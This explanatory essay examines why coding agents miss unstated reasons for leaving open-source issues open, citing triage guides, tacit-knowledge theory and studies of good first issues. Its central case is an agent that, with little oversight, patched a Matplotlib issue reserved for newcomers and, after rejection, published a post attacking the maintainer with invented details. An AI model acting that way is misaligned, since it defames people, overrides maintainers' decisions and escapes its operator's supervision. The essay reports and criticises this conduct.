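# Why autonomous coding agents miss the unwritten social context of open issues

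## What does an open issue leave unsaid?

Most software projects keep a list of issues, which are bug reports, feature requests and tasks still to be done. In open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, this list is usually public. The maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes, decide what happens to each issue. Programmers now also give issues to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading and editing a project's files, running its tests and, in some cases, submitting the result.

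An open issue is often a request for a fix, but a project's members also leave some issues open on purpose. They may be keeping an easy one for a beginner to learn on, or they may have put off a decision because every fix they know of would make something worse for somebody. Or the fault may matter so little that checking a repair would take more effort than the repair is worth. The wording of the issue can be identical in all these cases, so an agent that treats every open issue as a job will sometimes do competent work that nobody wants. Whether it could avoid this depends on whether and where the members recorded their reasons.

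### From report to merged change

After somebody files a report, other people sort it, which programmers call triage. Matplotlib, the Python plotting library where an agent took on an issue meant for newcomers, has published its routine. In an older edition of its *Bug triaging and issue curation*, the triager first thanks the reporter, then closes the issue if it is really a question about how to use the library. Next, the triager checks that the reporter has given the software versions and a short example that reproduces the fault. The triager then finds out whether the feature used to work. If it did, the fault is a regression, which has the highest priority. After searching for duplicates, the triager adds labels such as "Bug" or "New feature". A clearly defined issue with a fairly simple fix gets "Good first issue". Anybody may help with the checking, but only members of the organisation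 can set labels or close issues. Outsiders can leave a recommendation in a comment.

Other projects record more of the decision. Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, has *Issue Triage Guidelines* under which a new issue carries the label "needs-triage" until the group that owns that part of the code accepts it. Django's *Triaging tickets* explains that the web framework's maintainers give each ticket a stage, though they describe their tracker as only "mostly accurate". The version 4.2 edition includes a "Someday/Maybe" stage for open tickets that are not a priority but describe long-term ideas the project might take up if an excellent patch arrived.

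Discussion under the issue may settle how to fix it, or whether to. Somebody then submits the change as a pull request, a proposed edit to the code that maintainers review and either merge into the project or close. According to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, the project does not assign issues to people. A contributor claims one by opening a pull request, and maintainers may close a second pull request for the same issue as a duplicate. An agent that submits a patch within minutes therefore takes the issue away from slower contributors, at least until its pull request stalls or a maintainer closes it. People still have to spend time reviewing the patch, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

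None of these steps closes a valid issue just because nobody wants a patch for it at present. OceanWolf (2018), in *please be slower to close bug reports from first-time reporters*, told Matplotlib's developers on their mailing list that "open" suggests that the issue still exists, and nothing about its triage state. That was one participant's view in an argument about etiquette, but it fits the routine described above.

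### What reaches the agent

GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, sells an agent called Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, when a user assigns Copilot an issue, the agent receives the title, the description and the comments that exist at that moment. It does not receive later comments on the issue, so if a maintainer writes "hold off, we promised this one to a student" ten minutes after the assignment, the agent will not see it. The agent works on a copy of the code and opens a draft pull request, which someone other than the person who made the request has to approve.

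Until recently, agents never saw a team's chat or meetings, but that gap has narrowed for some agents. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview that lets teams start Copilot from a conversation in Slack, a workplace chat service, and let it use that conversation as context. GitHub (2026) made a parallel announcement for Microsoft Teams, where people can hand the agent a task during a meeting.

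This gap has narrowed mainly for insiders. Only people with write access to the code can have the agent make changes from Slack, and GitHub bars outside collaborators from starting or steering a session there. A volunteer who uses an agent on somebody else's project can give it little beyond the public record. Even inside a team, the agent gets the conversation in which somebody called on it, but not an argument the same people had two years earlier in another channel or over lunch, unless a participant brings it up.

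### The same issue in four projects

Suppose a library for handling tables has this open issue: "export_csv() writes the header row twice when the table is empty. Expected: one header row." The reporter has attached a four-line example, and a maintainer has confirmed the bug. The fix is one extra condition in one function.

In the simplest project, an open issue leaves nothing unsaid. The maintainers want the bug fixed, so the right response is a patch, and an agent that held back would have failed.

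In another project, the maintainers have picked this bug as an exercise for a workshop in October because it is small. That makes it a reserved issue, one left open for a certain kind of contributor. They mainly want someone to go through code review for the first time, and fixing the header row is secondary. The agent should leave the code alone, though it might offer a hint about where to look if the project welcomes comments from agents.

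Now suppose that several companies' import scripts rely on the doubled header to recognise an empty export. The maintainers agree that the behaviour is wrong, but they have decided not to change it before the next major version, when users expect breaking changes. This is a deferred trade-off, a known problem that stays because every fix has a drawback the project has not agreed to accept. The one-line patch would pass the library's tests but break those companies' scripts. A useful contributor would ask whether the decision still stands, or suggest a way to make the change that gives users warning.

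In the last project, hardly anyone exports an empty table, the module is due for replacement, and the two people who understand it have forty pull requests waiting. The patch would be correct and harmless, but reviewing it would still take one of them half an hour. For a low-priority change like this, it makes sense to ask first whether anybody would review it, or to wait until somebody is editing that function anyway.

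An agent should therefore leave the code unchanged in some of these projects but not in the first, so a general instruction to be cautious would only replace one mistake with another. The right choice also depends on who is asking. If the maintainer who set the issue aside for the workshop assigns it to an agent herself, she has presumably lifted the reservation.

### Where the reasons sit

The reason for leaving an issue open is easiest to find when it is written in the issue itself, such as in a comment reading "please leave this for the October workshop". Any agent that receives the thread also receives that comment.

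A reason may also be written down elsewhere in the project, as with Matplotlib's "Good first issue" label. According to the triage guide, the label rates difficulty and marks issues where the problem is clear and the fix looks easy. According to the contributing guide, though, these issues "do not need urgent resolution" and exist to bring in newcomers who may stay, and the maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for them. An agent that reads the label but not the contributing guide could reasonably take it as an invitation.

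Other reasons aren't stated anywhere, but an attentive reader could infer them from past behaviour. Three earlier patches to export_csv(), all closed after somebody mentioned import scripts, would be strong evidence of a deferred trade-off. Pull requests to the old module that sat for eight months would suggest that nobody has time for it.

The remaining reasons are in people's heads. The best evidence of how much ends up there is *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), in which Aranda and Venolia reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft. They built each history in layers, starting with the bug database alone, then adding an automated search of email and other records, a human reading of the same material, and finally interviews with the people involved, 26 in all. For one security bug, the two automated layers yielded 11 events and the human reading 138, and the interviews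 added nothing. For a bug that had come up through customer support, the count rose from 17 to 78 to 149 over the first three layers, and the interviews brought it to 220.

The jump at the third layer is encouraging for agents. In 2009 only a person could connect a passing remark in one record to a discussion in another, but a language model can now do some of that reading if it has access to the material. The last layer is less encouraging. In nine of the ten cases, all the electronic traces together still omitted important details, and Aranda and Venolia found that "why" questions were probably the hardest to answer from records. One was why a triage group had decided against fixing a particular bug. The team was in the middle of a "bug bash", an organised hunt for new bugs, and held face-to-face triage meetings every day, where most bugs got a minute of discussion or less. In another case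 the record read "Won't Fix" when it should have read "By Design". That is a serious error for an outsider wondering whether to send a patch, because "Won't Fix" marks a fault that the team will not repair, whereas the team intended this behaviour.

Ten bugs at one company are a small sample. The accompanying survey drew 110 replies from 1,500 invitations, and 10 percent of respondents said the recorded resolution of their latest bug was inaccurate. Aranda and Venolia also allow that open-source projects may suffer less from the problem because their members communicate more in writing. That is plausible up to a point, but Matplotlib runs a monthly meeting and a chat room for new contributors, and groups within Kubernetes do some of their triage in scheduled calls. Matplotlib does publish notes of its meetings. The Microsoft bugs were also all closed, which required someone to enter a reason,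 but no one has to enter a reason for leaving an issue open.

### Unsaid, or impossible to say?

Software engineers often call this sort of background "tacit", a word that comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1966) observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. The rule is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but nobody learns to ride from it. People likewise recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a written rule needs somebody who understands how to apply it.

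The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying how physicists learn to copy one another's apparatus, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. If a project's reasons were all of this kind, better documentation would do little for an agent or for anyone else. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and nobody can at present foresee how to spell it out. Collins's example is a master baker's judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins adds that all three feel the same from the outside, because a person who lacks the knowledge has to get it through contact with those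 who have it.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) shows that relational tacit knowledge can be hard to pass on even though it could be put into words. Physicists in Moscow had reported since about 1980 that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extraordinarily slowly. Western laboratories could not reproduce the figures, and some doubted them. A group in Glasgow succeeded in the summer of 1999, after a Moscow physicist had come to work beside them. Among other things, they learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread and to spend half as long pumping out the air in trial runs. Each tip fits in a sentence. Collins classes them as concealment or "mismatched salience", where one side does not realise that the thing needs telling and the other does not know to ask.

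*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, argues that Collins ends up classifying the things known rather than people's knowledge of them. That may be a real fault in a theory of knowledge, but it matters little for open issues, because the practical question is about the thing known, namely whether a maintainer could have written the reason down.

Research on coding agents already assumes that unstated knowledge can be written down, at least for technical matters. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' failures on specialised code to missing tacit knowledge, meaning rules that developers absorb but rarely record. To record these rules, they have an agent rewrite functions whose original bodies are hidden, compare the output of its versions with that of the originals, and turn the differences into short notes for later tasks. With the notes,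 the share of tasks that one agent solved on a benchmark of such code rose from 19.1 to 32.1 percent. Knowledge that works as a written note is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't.

However, the notes were about how to write code. In a sample of 75, two engineers found business rules, ways of calling other components, unwritten assumptions about inputs, error handling and a few points of style. None of the categories covered whether anybody wanted the change. The method would struggle to discover that, because it learns from incorrect outputs, and a patch for the workshop's bug produces the right output. Jiang and colleagues also report that in one case they examined closely, the agent showed no sign of noticing that it lacked information, even though the gap was technical and a test would later fail.

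The imaginary maintainers could easily have stated most of what they left out of their issue. "We are saving this for October" is a complete explanation, and so is "removing the second header breaks people's import scripts". Much of the tacit context around open issues is probably of this relational kind, left unsaid because the tracker's usual readers were there when the decision was made, although nobody has measured how much. Low priority is harder to explain. A maintainer can state that a module is due for replacement, but her sense of which small repairs are still worth half an hour of review is closer to the baker's judgement of a loaf, and she might not be able to write a rule for it that she would follow herself.

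## What happened when an agent took a newcomers' issue at matplotlib?

In February 2026, a coding agent submitted a patch for an issue that Matplotlib's maintainers were keeping for newcomers, much as the imaginary maintainers kept the header-row bug for their October workshop. The dispute was public, so readers can compare what the maintainers had written down beforehand with what they explained afterwards.

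Issue 31130 proposed a small speed-up. Matplotlib's code often calls np.column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy that places lists of numbers side by side as columns, and in some cases another function does the same job faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, had discovered this. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of blog posts about the case, he recalls spending more time writing up the issue, describing the solution and benchmarking it than the change itself would have taken. He wanted to give a beginner something useful and low-risk to work on, and the issue was labeled "Good first issue".

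The gain was modest. The agent later put it at 36 percent, in a passage Mossdorf quotes in *WTF*, a report for the German technology site Heise. That percentage was probably Shambaugh's measurement, since he had already run the benchmarks. Fuqua estimates in *The Agentic Smack-Down* that the change saves perhaps 25 microseconds per call. Both figures describe only the call itself, and drawing a plot involves much other work.

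### The patch

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little oversight. It opened pull request 31132 on 10 February and published an account of the work, *First Open Source Contribution*, dated the same day (Rathbun, 2026).

The agent first used a script to replace all 52 uses of np.column_stack, across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated checks failed almost immediately. The substitute, np.vstack followed by .T, stacks its inputs as rows and then turns the rows into columns. This gives the same result for two plain lists of equal length, but not always for a list and a table. In the agent's example, the code adds a list of 19 numbers to a table with 19 rows and 3 columns. np.column_stack makes the list a fourth column, but np.vstack fails because it would add the list as a twentieth row, and the table's rows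 hold only three numbers. The agent cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the checks passed. Its written summary still wrongly recommends the same substitute for joining two tables. With a pair of 19-by-3 tables, that would produce 3 rows and 38 columns instead of 19 rows and 6 columns.

The account lists four lessons, all technical: mechanical replacement is dangerous, run the tests locally first, make smaller changes, and learn how NumPy's stacking functions differ. Under next steps, the agent planned to look for more "good first issue" tasks "to build experience with open-source workflows". So it had the label's purpose roughly right, but it had not considered that the maintainers might not count an agent as a newcomer.

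### The rejection and the replies

Shambaugh closed the pull request within about a day. Mossdorf quotes his comment that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Fuqua adds that the comment pointed to the discussion under the original issue.

The agent responded with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in the thread. The post attributed the rejection to prejudice, speculated that Shambaugh felt threatened, and contrasted the agent's 36 percent improvement with a 25 percent improvement by Shambaugh that the project had accepted. Shambaugh objects that the post left out context and presented invented details as fact. The post made the case famous, but he calls the closure itself routine, so the publicity doesn't show how often agents take reserved issues.

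Tim Hoffmann, a core developer, then explained the decision in the thread. As Fuqua summarises the comment, good first issues exist so that people can learn how to work with the project, including how to read its guidelines and respond to a review, and an agent does not need that practice. Hoffmann also raised an objection that would apply to any issue: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." An agent can produce any number of patches with little effort, while a few core developers still review each one by hand. The project therefore requires a person to review AI-written code before submitting it.

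Beginners' patches also take up reviewers' time, so saving time would not by itself justify favouring beginners. Shambaugh had already spent more time on this issue than making the change himself would have taken. The maintainers accept that loss because a beginner may stay and become more useful. They did not expect this of an agent, which Shambaugh calls "ephemeral". This agent did keep files from one session to the next and write down what it had learned, but the files were on its operator's machine, and the account went quiet soon after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

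Shambaugh replied in the thread that runtime performance was one goal among many, alongside review burden, trust, communication and the health of the community. He added that the community had been entirely human until a few weeks earlier, and its norms and policies were designed with that in mind. He held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He said that if the agent disagreed with a decision, it should first leave a comment asking for an explanation.

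The agent apologised in the thread and in another post. According to Mossdorf, it admitted that it had crossed a line and promised to read project guidelines more carefully before contributing. By Shambaugh's count, the patch, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity.

Nobody made the change, because the maintainers decided after further discussion that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort. Shambaugh acknowledges that they would not have merged the code anyway. In a comment on his post, a reader objected that a human who had taken the issue would have wasted their time too. Another replied that a human would at least have received feedback to learn from. That is fair, though a beginner might still have found the rejection discouraging.

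The agent could not have read this judgement beforehand, because the maintainers reached it only after the pull request. It might have found part of the problem by running the benchmark on several machines, which would have shown whether the gain held up. The project's tests had caught the faulty replacements, but passing the tests did not show that the speed-up was worth having.

### What the agent could have read

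The most visible clue was the label "Good first issue", which marks an issue as suitable for somebody's first contribution, and this was the agent's first contribution to Matplotlib. GitHub also lets projects add a short description to each label. In May 2024, the description on Matplotlib's *Issues* page was "Open a pull request against these issues if there are no active ones!" It doesn't mention newcomers or humans. The maintainers may have changed it in the 21 months before the case, but if they had not, the agent followed it.

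The contributing guide was less inviting, but it did not reserve these issues either. In the guide for version 3.10.5, Matplotlib told readers that "any contributions are welcome" and that it had marked some issues as "particularly suited for new contributors". A much older Matplotlib guide has the same wording. Version 3.10.5 predates the case by several months. Ecosyste.ms' listing of the project's tracker, *GitHub / matplotlib/matplotlib issues and pull requests*, shows the developers already merging version 3.10.7 around October 2025.

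That guide also had a section called "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage". Matplotlib expected "authentic engagement", warned against posting language model output as comments, and required anyone using AI "as an aid" to understand the changes fully and be able to explain why they were correct. The template for new pull requests referred to this section. The agent may never have seen the template, because it used GitHub's command-line tool, which lets users supply the description directly.

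The wording had probably not changed by February. TCG's *An AI agent helped got rejected and retaliated*, a company blog post written after the incident, describes a section with the same title and requirement. The older guide shows that the maintainers did not add this section in response to the incident, although TCG writes that the guide "now" contains it. They were also already working on the subject. A pull request from about January 2026 proposed that the bot which greets new contributors should ask them about AI use, and Ecosyste.ms still listed the pull request as open in April.

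The explicit rule against AI-generated pull requests for good first issues is in a later edition, the guide for version 3.11.0, which Matplotlib (2026) released on 11 June. The same guide lists agents that open issues, submit pull requests or post comments among the unacceptable uses of AI. Either rule would have settled the dispute, but both seem to have been written after it. LLVM, a compiler project, also has a written rule about good first issues.

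That leaves the issue thread as the only place where the maintainers may have stated the reservation before the agent acted. Shambaugh's closing comment relied on a discussion there, but neither Fuqua nor Mossdorf reports its wording or whether it came before the pull request. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so only one other entry came between issue 31130 and pull request 31132. Judging by the listing from Ecosyste.ms, matplotlib was receiving around five entries a day that winter, so the thread was probably less than a day old when the agent opened the pull request. A maintainer could have written the decisive comment in that time, or just after the agent last looked.

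### Could it have known?

Matplotlib accepted AI-assisted code if a person understood it and took responsibility for it. Separately, it was keeping this issue for a human beginner. An experienced programmer who checked the same patch and submitted it under their own name would have met the condition on AI but still taken a beginner's exercise. Accounts of the case often merge these two norms. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), for instance, says the patch was rejected because the project did not accept submissions from AI.

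Matplotlib's written policy required a responsible person. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* describes the policy as clear and says that the people using the agent did not respect it. The policy was somewhat less clear from an agent's position. It was addressed to people using AI as an aid, and an agent could take its conditions as met, since this one had explained its changes at length. That reading would be strained, though, because an "aid" presupposes a person who is doing the work, and as far as anyone knows, no person had reviewed this patch before the agent submitted it.

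The reservation for human beginners is harder to find, since it does not appear in the label, the description as of 2024 or the guide for 3.10.5. Shambaugh nevertheless told the agent that any one of the contributing guide, the issue's comments or the project's README file would have shown it that the maintainers were not accepting AI contributions here, and why. That seems too strong, at least for the guide. His remark about an entirely human community better explains the omission. Until agents arrived, every newcomer was human, so nobody had a reason to specify it.

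Still, an agent could have inferred a good deal without being told. A maintainer had found the improvement, measured it and described the solution, but had not made the change, which would have taken him less time than the write-up. Together with the label, that suggests he had left it as practice for a newcomer. The section on AI should then have raised a doubt about whether he meant it for an unsupervised agent. I would not expect every reader to be confident of that conclusion, but there was enough evidence to justify posting a one-line question under the issue before writing any code.

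Shambaugh notes that there are no activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, so outsiders can't tell whether it read the guide or the thread before it started. It may have skipped the guide, or it may have read the guide and found nothing that seemed to rule it out. The four technical lessons in its first post suggest inattention. So does its later promise to read guidelines more carefully, although an agent under criticism might produce such a promise whatever it had read. After the rejection, the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and complained that he had hidden other bots' comments on the issue, so it could have done similar research before writing the patch.

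### What the operator had asked for

The person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's main task was to "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs." The agent scheduled its own reminders to look for projects, submit changes and answer comments. The operator reported giving it very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When the agent passed on a comment from a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

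None of those steps involved finding out whether a project wanted the fix. The agent's personality file, which the operator also published, did include an instruction to read the documentation and check the context, but only as a way of solving problems without help. The agent was supposed to ask only if it was stuck. An agent doesn't get stuck on an issue reserved for newcomers, because it can still edit the code and pass the tests, and the first sign of trouble is a maintainer closing the pull request. The file also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, which may help to explain the attack post but has less to do with the choice of issue.

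All of this depends on an anonymous person's account. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, pointed out early on that a person could easily prompt an agent to behave this way while staying in full control. Shambaugh later gave 75 percent odds that the agent wrote the attack on its own, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. He gave no odds for how the agent came to choose issue 31130. The operator reported switching between several models from different companies but did not say which one wrote the patch.

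## Why do projects keep easy issues for newcomers?

Maintainers other than Shambaugh also deliberately leave quick fixes undone. In OpenSauced's *good first issues dont exist*, a maintainer recalls leaving a roughly ten-minute task for a newcomer. The person who took it kept contributing all summer and later joined OpenSauced as a full-time engineer.

Projects that keep easy issues for newcomers, as Matplotlib does, give up maintainers' time in the hope of gaining contributors, and the fixes themselves are incidental. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maintainer could fix an easy issue in ten minutes but instead spends two hours writing it up and coaching a beginner through review. That takes an extra 110 minutes. If one beginner in twenty stays, that person has to save the maintainers about 37 hours to make up for the extra time spent on all twenty, which a regular contributor could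 plausibly do within a year. An agent that patches the same issue saves the project at most ten minutes, or nothing if the review takes longer than that, and leaves one fewer issue for beginners to start on.

There are few real figures for this calculation. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified 1,020 good first issues that newcomers had solved, and in 524 of those cases the newcomer contributed again. That rate is much higher than one in twenty, but it may include newcomers who made only one more change, and it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor* (Turzo, Sultana and Bosu, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that most people who hope to become long-term contributors never do.

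### What newcomers get stuck on

A capable programmer can still fail to get a first change into an unfamiliar project. *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) lists 58 barriers, drawn from 21 earlier studies, feedback from nine students, 24 answers to a question sent to projects, and interviews with 36 developers. Forty-five are technical, such as getting the software to run or finding a way through the code, and the other 13 are social. One student reported that nobody answered a forum post, so the students put a lot of effort into something other people were already doing. An experienced developer admitted once giving up on a bug because they were too shy to ask for help. Difficulty finding a mentor came up in all four kinds of source and in seven projects, though only five of the 36 interviewees mentioned it. The list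 shows what can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how often each problem occurs.

The "good first issue" label removes the obstacle of choosing a task. A small change also leaves less code to understand, so the newcomer can concentrate on building the software, submitting the patch and answering a reviewer. The Apache Software Foundation's *What are “Good First Issues”?* notes that people can usually start on such issues without contacting a contributor first. An agent that took this advice literally would start coding immediately.

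For many of the other obstacles, newcomers need help from a person. In the 2023 study, Tan and colleagues examined 48,402 closed good first issues from 964 repositories. They defined experts as the most active fifth of a project's contributors over the previous year. Experts had taken part in about 70 percent of the issues, usually with one expert leaving two comments. When an expert answered a newcomer, half of the first answers came within 8.5 hours.

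The researchers also read 43 of the longer discussions closely. Some of the advice was technical, such as which file to change, but much of it was about project norms, such as how much to put into one pull request and who may mark a review comment as resolved. Newcomers often learned these norms by breaking one and being corrected. Such mistakes do less harm on an easy issue, because little depends on the code.

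It is less clear whether such help produces contributors who stay. Tan and colleagues compared the 1,020 issues solved by newcomers with 1,020 solved by experienced developers. The odds that the solver was a newcomer were about twice as high when an expert had been involved, after controlling for other features of the issue and the project. (The paper reports a 71 percent increase, but 0.71 appears to be a log-odds coefficient, and *e*<sup>0.71</sup> is about 2.) Among newcomers who succeeded, however, the odds of contributing again were roughly half as high when an expert had been involved.

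The researchers suspect that newcomers who manage alone were already more able and more committed. That is plausible, since experts have less reason to step in when a newcomer is doing well, and the statistical model explains very little of the variation in who stays. Still, the result does not support the idea that coaching turns newcomers into regular contributors.

### Who solves the labelled issues

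Newcomers often do not get the issues that maintainers label for them. Tan, Zhou and Sun (2020), in *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub*, studied 9,368 such issues in 816 popular projects and found that somebody other than a newcomer had solved almost half. The issues also tended to stay open longer than ordinary ones, although they are supposed to be easier. In the 2023 study, newcomers had solved only 26 percent of the 3,875 issues whose solver the researchers could identify. That study covered only projects with at least 30 good first issues, so the lower share may not reflect a trend.

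Experienced developers solve so many of these labelled issues that the label is only weak evidence that an issue is reserved for newcomers. Some maintainers presumably use it only to rate difficulty, while others hold an issue for newcomers for a while and then lose patience. Neither study separated these cases, so nobody knows what share of good first issues an agent should leave alone.

### Fewer labels and fewer merges

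The best record of recent changes is *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026), which covers 37 of the most popular software projects on GitHub from July 2021 to June 2025. Of the 406,826 issues in the study, 3,300 had a "good first issue" label, and seven of the projects never used the label.

Labelled issues fell from 0.91 percent of all issues before January 2024 to 0.63 percent afterwards. Of the 30 projects that used labels, 21 had no significant trend, seven showed a clear decline and two showed an increase. The overall decline remained when the researchers left out the five projects with the largest drops.

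Newcomers opened pull requests for 27 percent of the labelled issues over the whole period, and the yearly figure stayed between 25 and 29 percent. But maintainers merged a smaller share of these pull requests each year, falling from 61.9 percent in the year ending in June 2023 to 48.5 percent in the next year and 42.2 percent in the last. Some of the last year's pull requests were still open when the researchers collected the data in November 2025. If maintainers eventually merged all of them, the last year's figure would rise to 52.8 percent, still below the first year's 61.9 percent.

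AI is a plausible reason for projects labelling fewer easy issues for newcomers. The maintainers of yt-dlp, a video downloader, introduced protections against spam in August 2024, and their use of the label then dropped sharply. The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, did not use the label for 17 months, and during that time they rewrote their contribution guidelines to reduce spam. Newcomers' descriptions of their patches also grew 57 percent longer over the period, and the jump came in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

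The study does not show whether AI caused the decline in merge rates. Hoshikawa and colleagues did not identify which pull requests people had written with AI, so they could not compare merge rates with and without it. Busier maintainers or stricter standards could have produced the same decline. Between the second year and the fourth, the merge rate for bug fixes fell from 83.5 to 45.9 percent, while the rate for new features stayed near 55 percent. Careless use of AI would presumably have lowered both. The maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, used the label less without changing their guidelines.

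The timing doesn't fit neatly either, since the labelled share held up for more than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An earlier version of the study, *Examining Changes in Good First Issue Practice and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2025), compared the periods before and after that release. The 2026 paper drops this framing, claims no causal relationship, and calls the link between spam and labelling anecdotal.

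"Newcomer" here means anyone submitting their first pull request to a given project, however experienced they are as a programmer. The researchers removed accounts that GitHub marks as bots, but an agent using an ordinary user account would have counted as a newcomer. Their data end eight months before the Matplotlib case, so they provide little evidence about agents that look for issues on their own.

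### What a finished patch tells a mentor

Maintainers have also used easy issues to find out who is worth teaching. This matters a great deal in Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with mentors since 2005 and pays the newcomers a stipend. Applicants often complete a few good first issues before mentors choose among them.

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 threads about AI, with 194 replies, from the programme's private mailing list for mentors between ChatGPT's release and March 2026, and on interviews with 15 mentors and organisers. The mentors said that a completed good first issue no longer shows that the applicant can program. One described applicants who "just AI it up" and then say they understood everything. Another chose someone whose proposal looked correct, and later discovered that the person could not use Git, the standard tool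 for recording changes to code. A third asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer.

Mentors still trusted a history of contributions built up over months, including how the person had responded to criticism. Some organisations watched applicants write code on a shared screen, or planned entry tasks that depend on knowing the project. During review, one mentor asked contributors why they had done something a certain way and how they had checked it, and took it as a warning if they couldn't answer. The other mentor received generated replies, so such questions probably work better in a live conversation than in writing.

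All of this takes time that mentors would otherwise spend teaching, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't handle the extra work. But one mentor thought AI helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions, and another would have struggled to keep up with mentoring without AI summaries. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, so they know what the newcomers learned only from mentors. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme.

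Easy issues therefore now serve the purpose maintainers kept them for less well. An easy issue can still start a newcomer's record, and it can teach something if the newcomer does the thinking. But if a beginner passes the issue to an AI tool and submits the result, the project loses much the same benefit as when an agent takes the issue unasked.

Maintainers also lose human contact when agents take easy issues. At the EuroPython conference in 2026, fifteen maintainers from scientific Python and Linux projects talked for over two hours about AI and open source. Wasser (2026) writes in *When the Human Disappears* that the group kept returning to this loss, though the organisers had expected to hear about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code. Helping someone get a first fix merged was what kept many of them going. One maintainer preferred to redo minor fixes from a bot by hand rather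 than merge them and give an agent the credit. Another accused a contributor of using AI and learned that the person had written the code the night before.

The participants in this pilot discussion had chosen to come, and their views on AI ranged from refusing to use it to fully embracing it. Still, the discussion suggests that counting review hours understates the downside of an agent's patch, because a volunteer who enjoys mentoring does not see the two hours in the earlier example as lost.

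### Does the practice waste fixes?

Hoshikawa and colleagues found newcomers' pull requests for only 27 percent of the labelled issues, but they did not find that the rest went unfixed, so an agent may have had fewer issues to fix than that figure suggests. Experienced contributors may have solved them, as they did in the two earlier studies, and the count would have missed some newcomers' patches that did not mention the issue in the standard form.

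Even if none of these issues were ever fixed, the loss would be small, at about 2,400 issues over four years, or 20 a year for each project that used the label. Projects in the sample received around 2,700 issues a year on average, so an agent that avoided every good first issue would still have more than 99 percent of a project's issues to choose from. Many of those would be harder, or unwanted for other reasons.

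Keeping an issue for newcomers can delay its fix by weeks. *Personalized First Issue Recommender for Newcomers in Open Source Projects* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified 199 good first issues in which 238 newcomers had shown interest, by commenting or otherwise taking part. Only 14 of the 238 solved the issue they had engaged with, and other newcomers solved the remaining issues. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a newcomer claimed an issue but did not know the format it involved. The resulting pull request closed after 26 days, and a second newcomer solved the issue four days later. In pandas, a Python library for data tables, a newcomer held an issue for 36 days before admitting they had no time for it, and the next person solved it in five days.

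Maintainers would do better not to reserve bugs that bother many users, because a month's delay matters for those. For other issues, the delay does little harm and is easy to end. If nobody suitable turns up, a maintainer can give the issue to an agent and have a patch within minutes, but once an agent has fixed an issue, it is no longer available to a beginner.

### Is open source still a place to learn?

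Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion and two related projects, doubts that training newcomers is still worth much. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026), he writes that he used to put new contributors first because his projects needed more people to write code and because teaching was an investment in the community.

Lamb thinks AI has weakened both reasons. Tools now generate far more code than maintainers can review, and they teach programming more conveniently than an overworked volunteer who takes weeks to reply. Many new contributors answer review comments within minutes with what looks like unedited AI output, so neither side learns anything. Someone signing as Andrew had already made part of this argument on a mailing list in January, writing that reviewers work more efficiently when they use the AI tools directly.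 Lamb's established contributors wait, and larger projects make less progress.

He now plans to favour pull requests from previous contributors, people who use the software, people whose work another contributor has approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He admits this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for newcomers but expects motivated ones to find a way.

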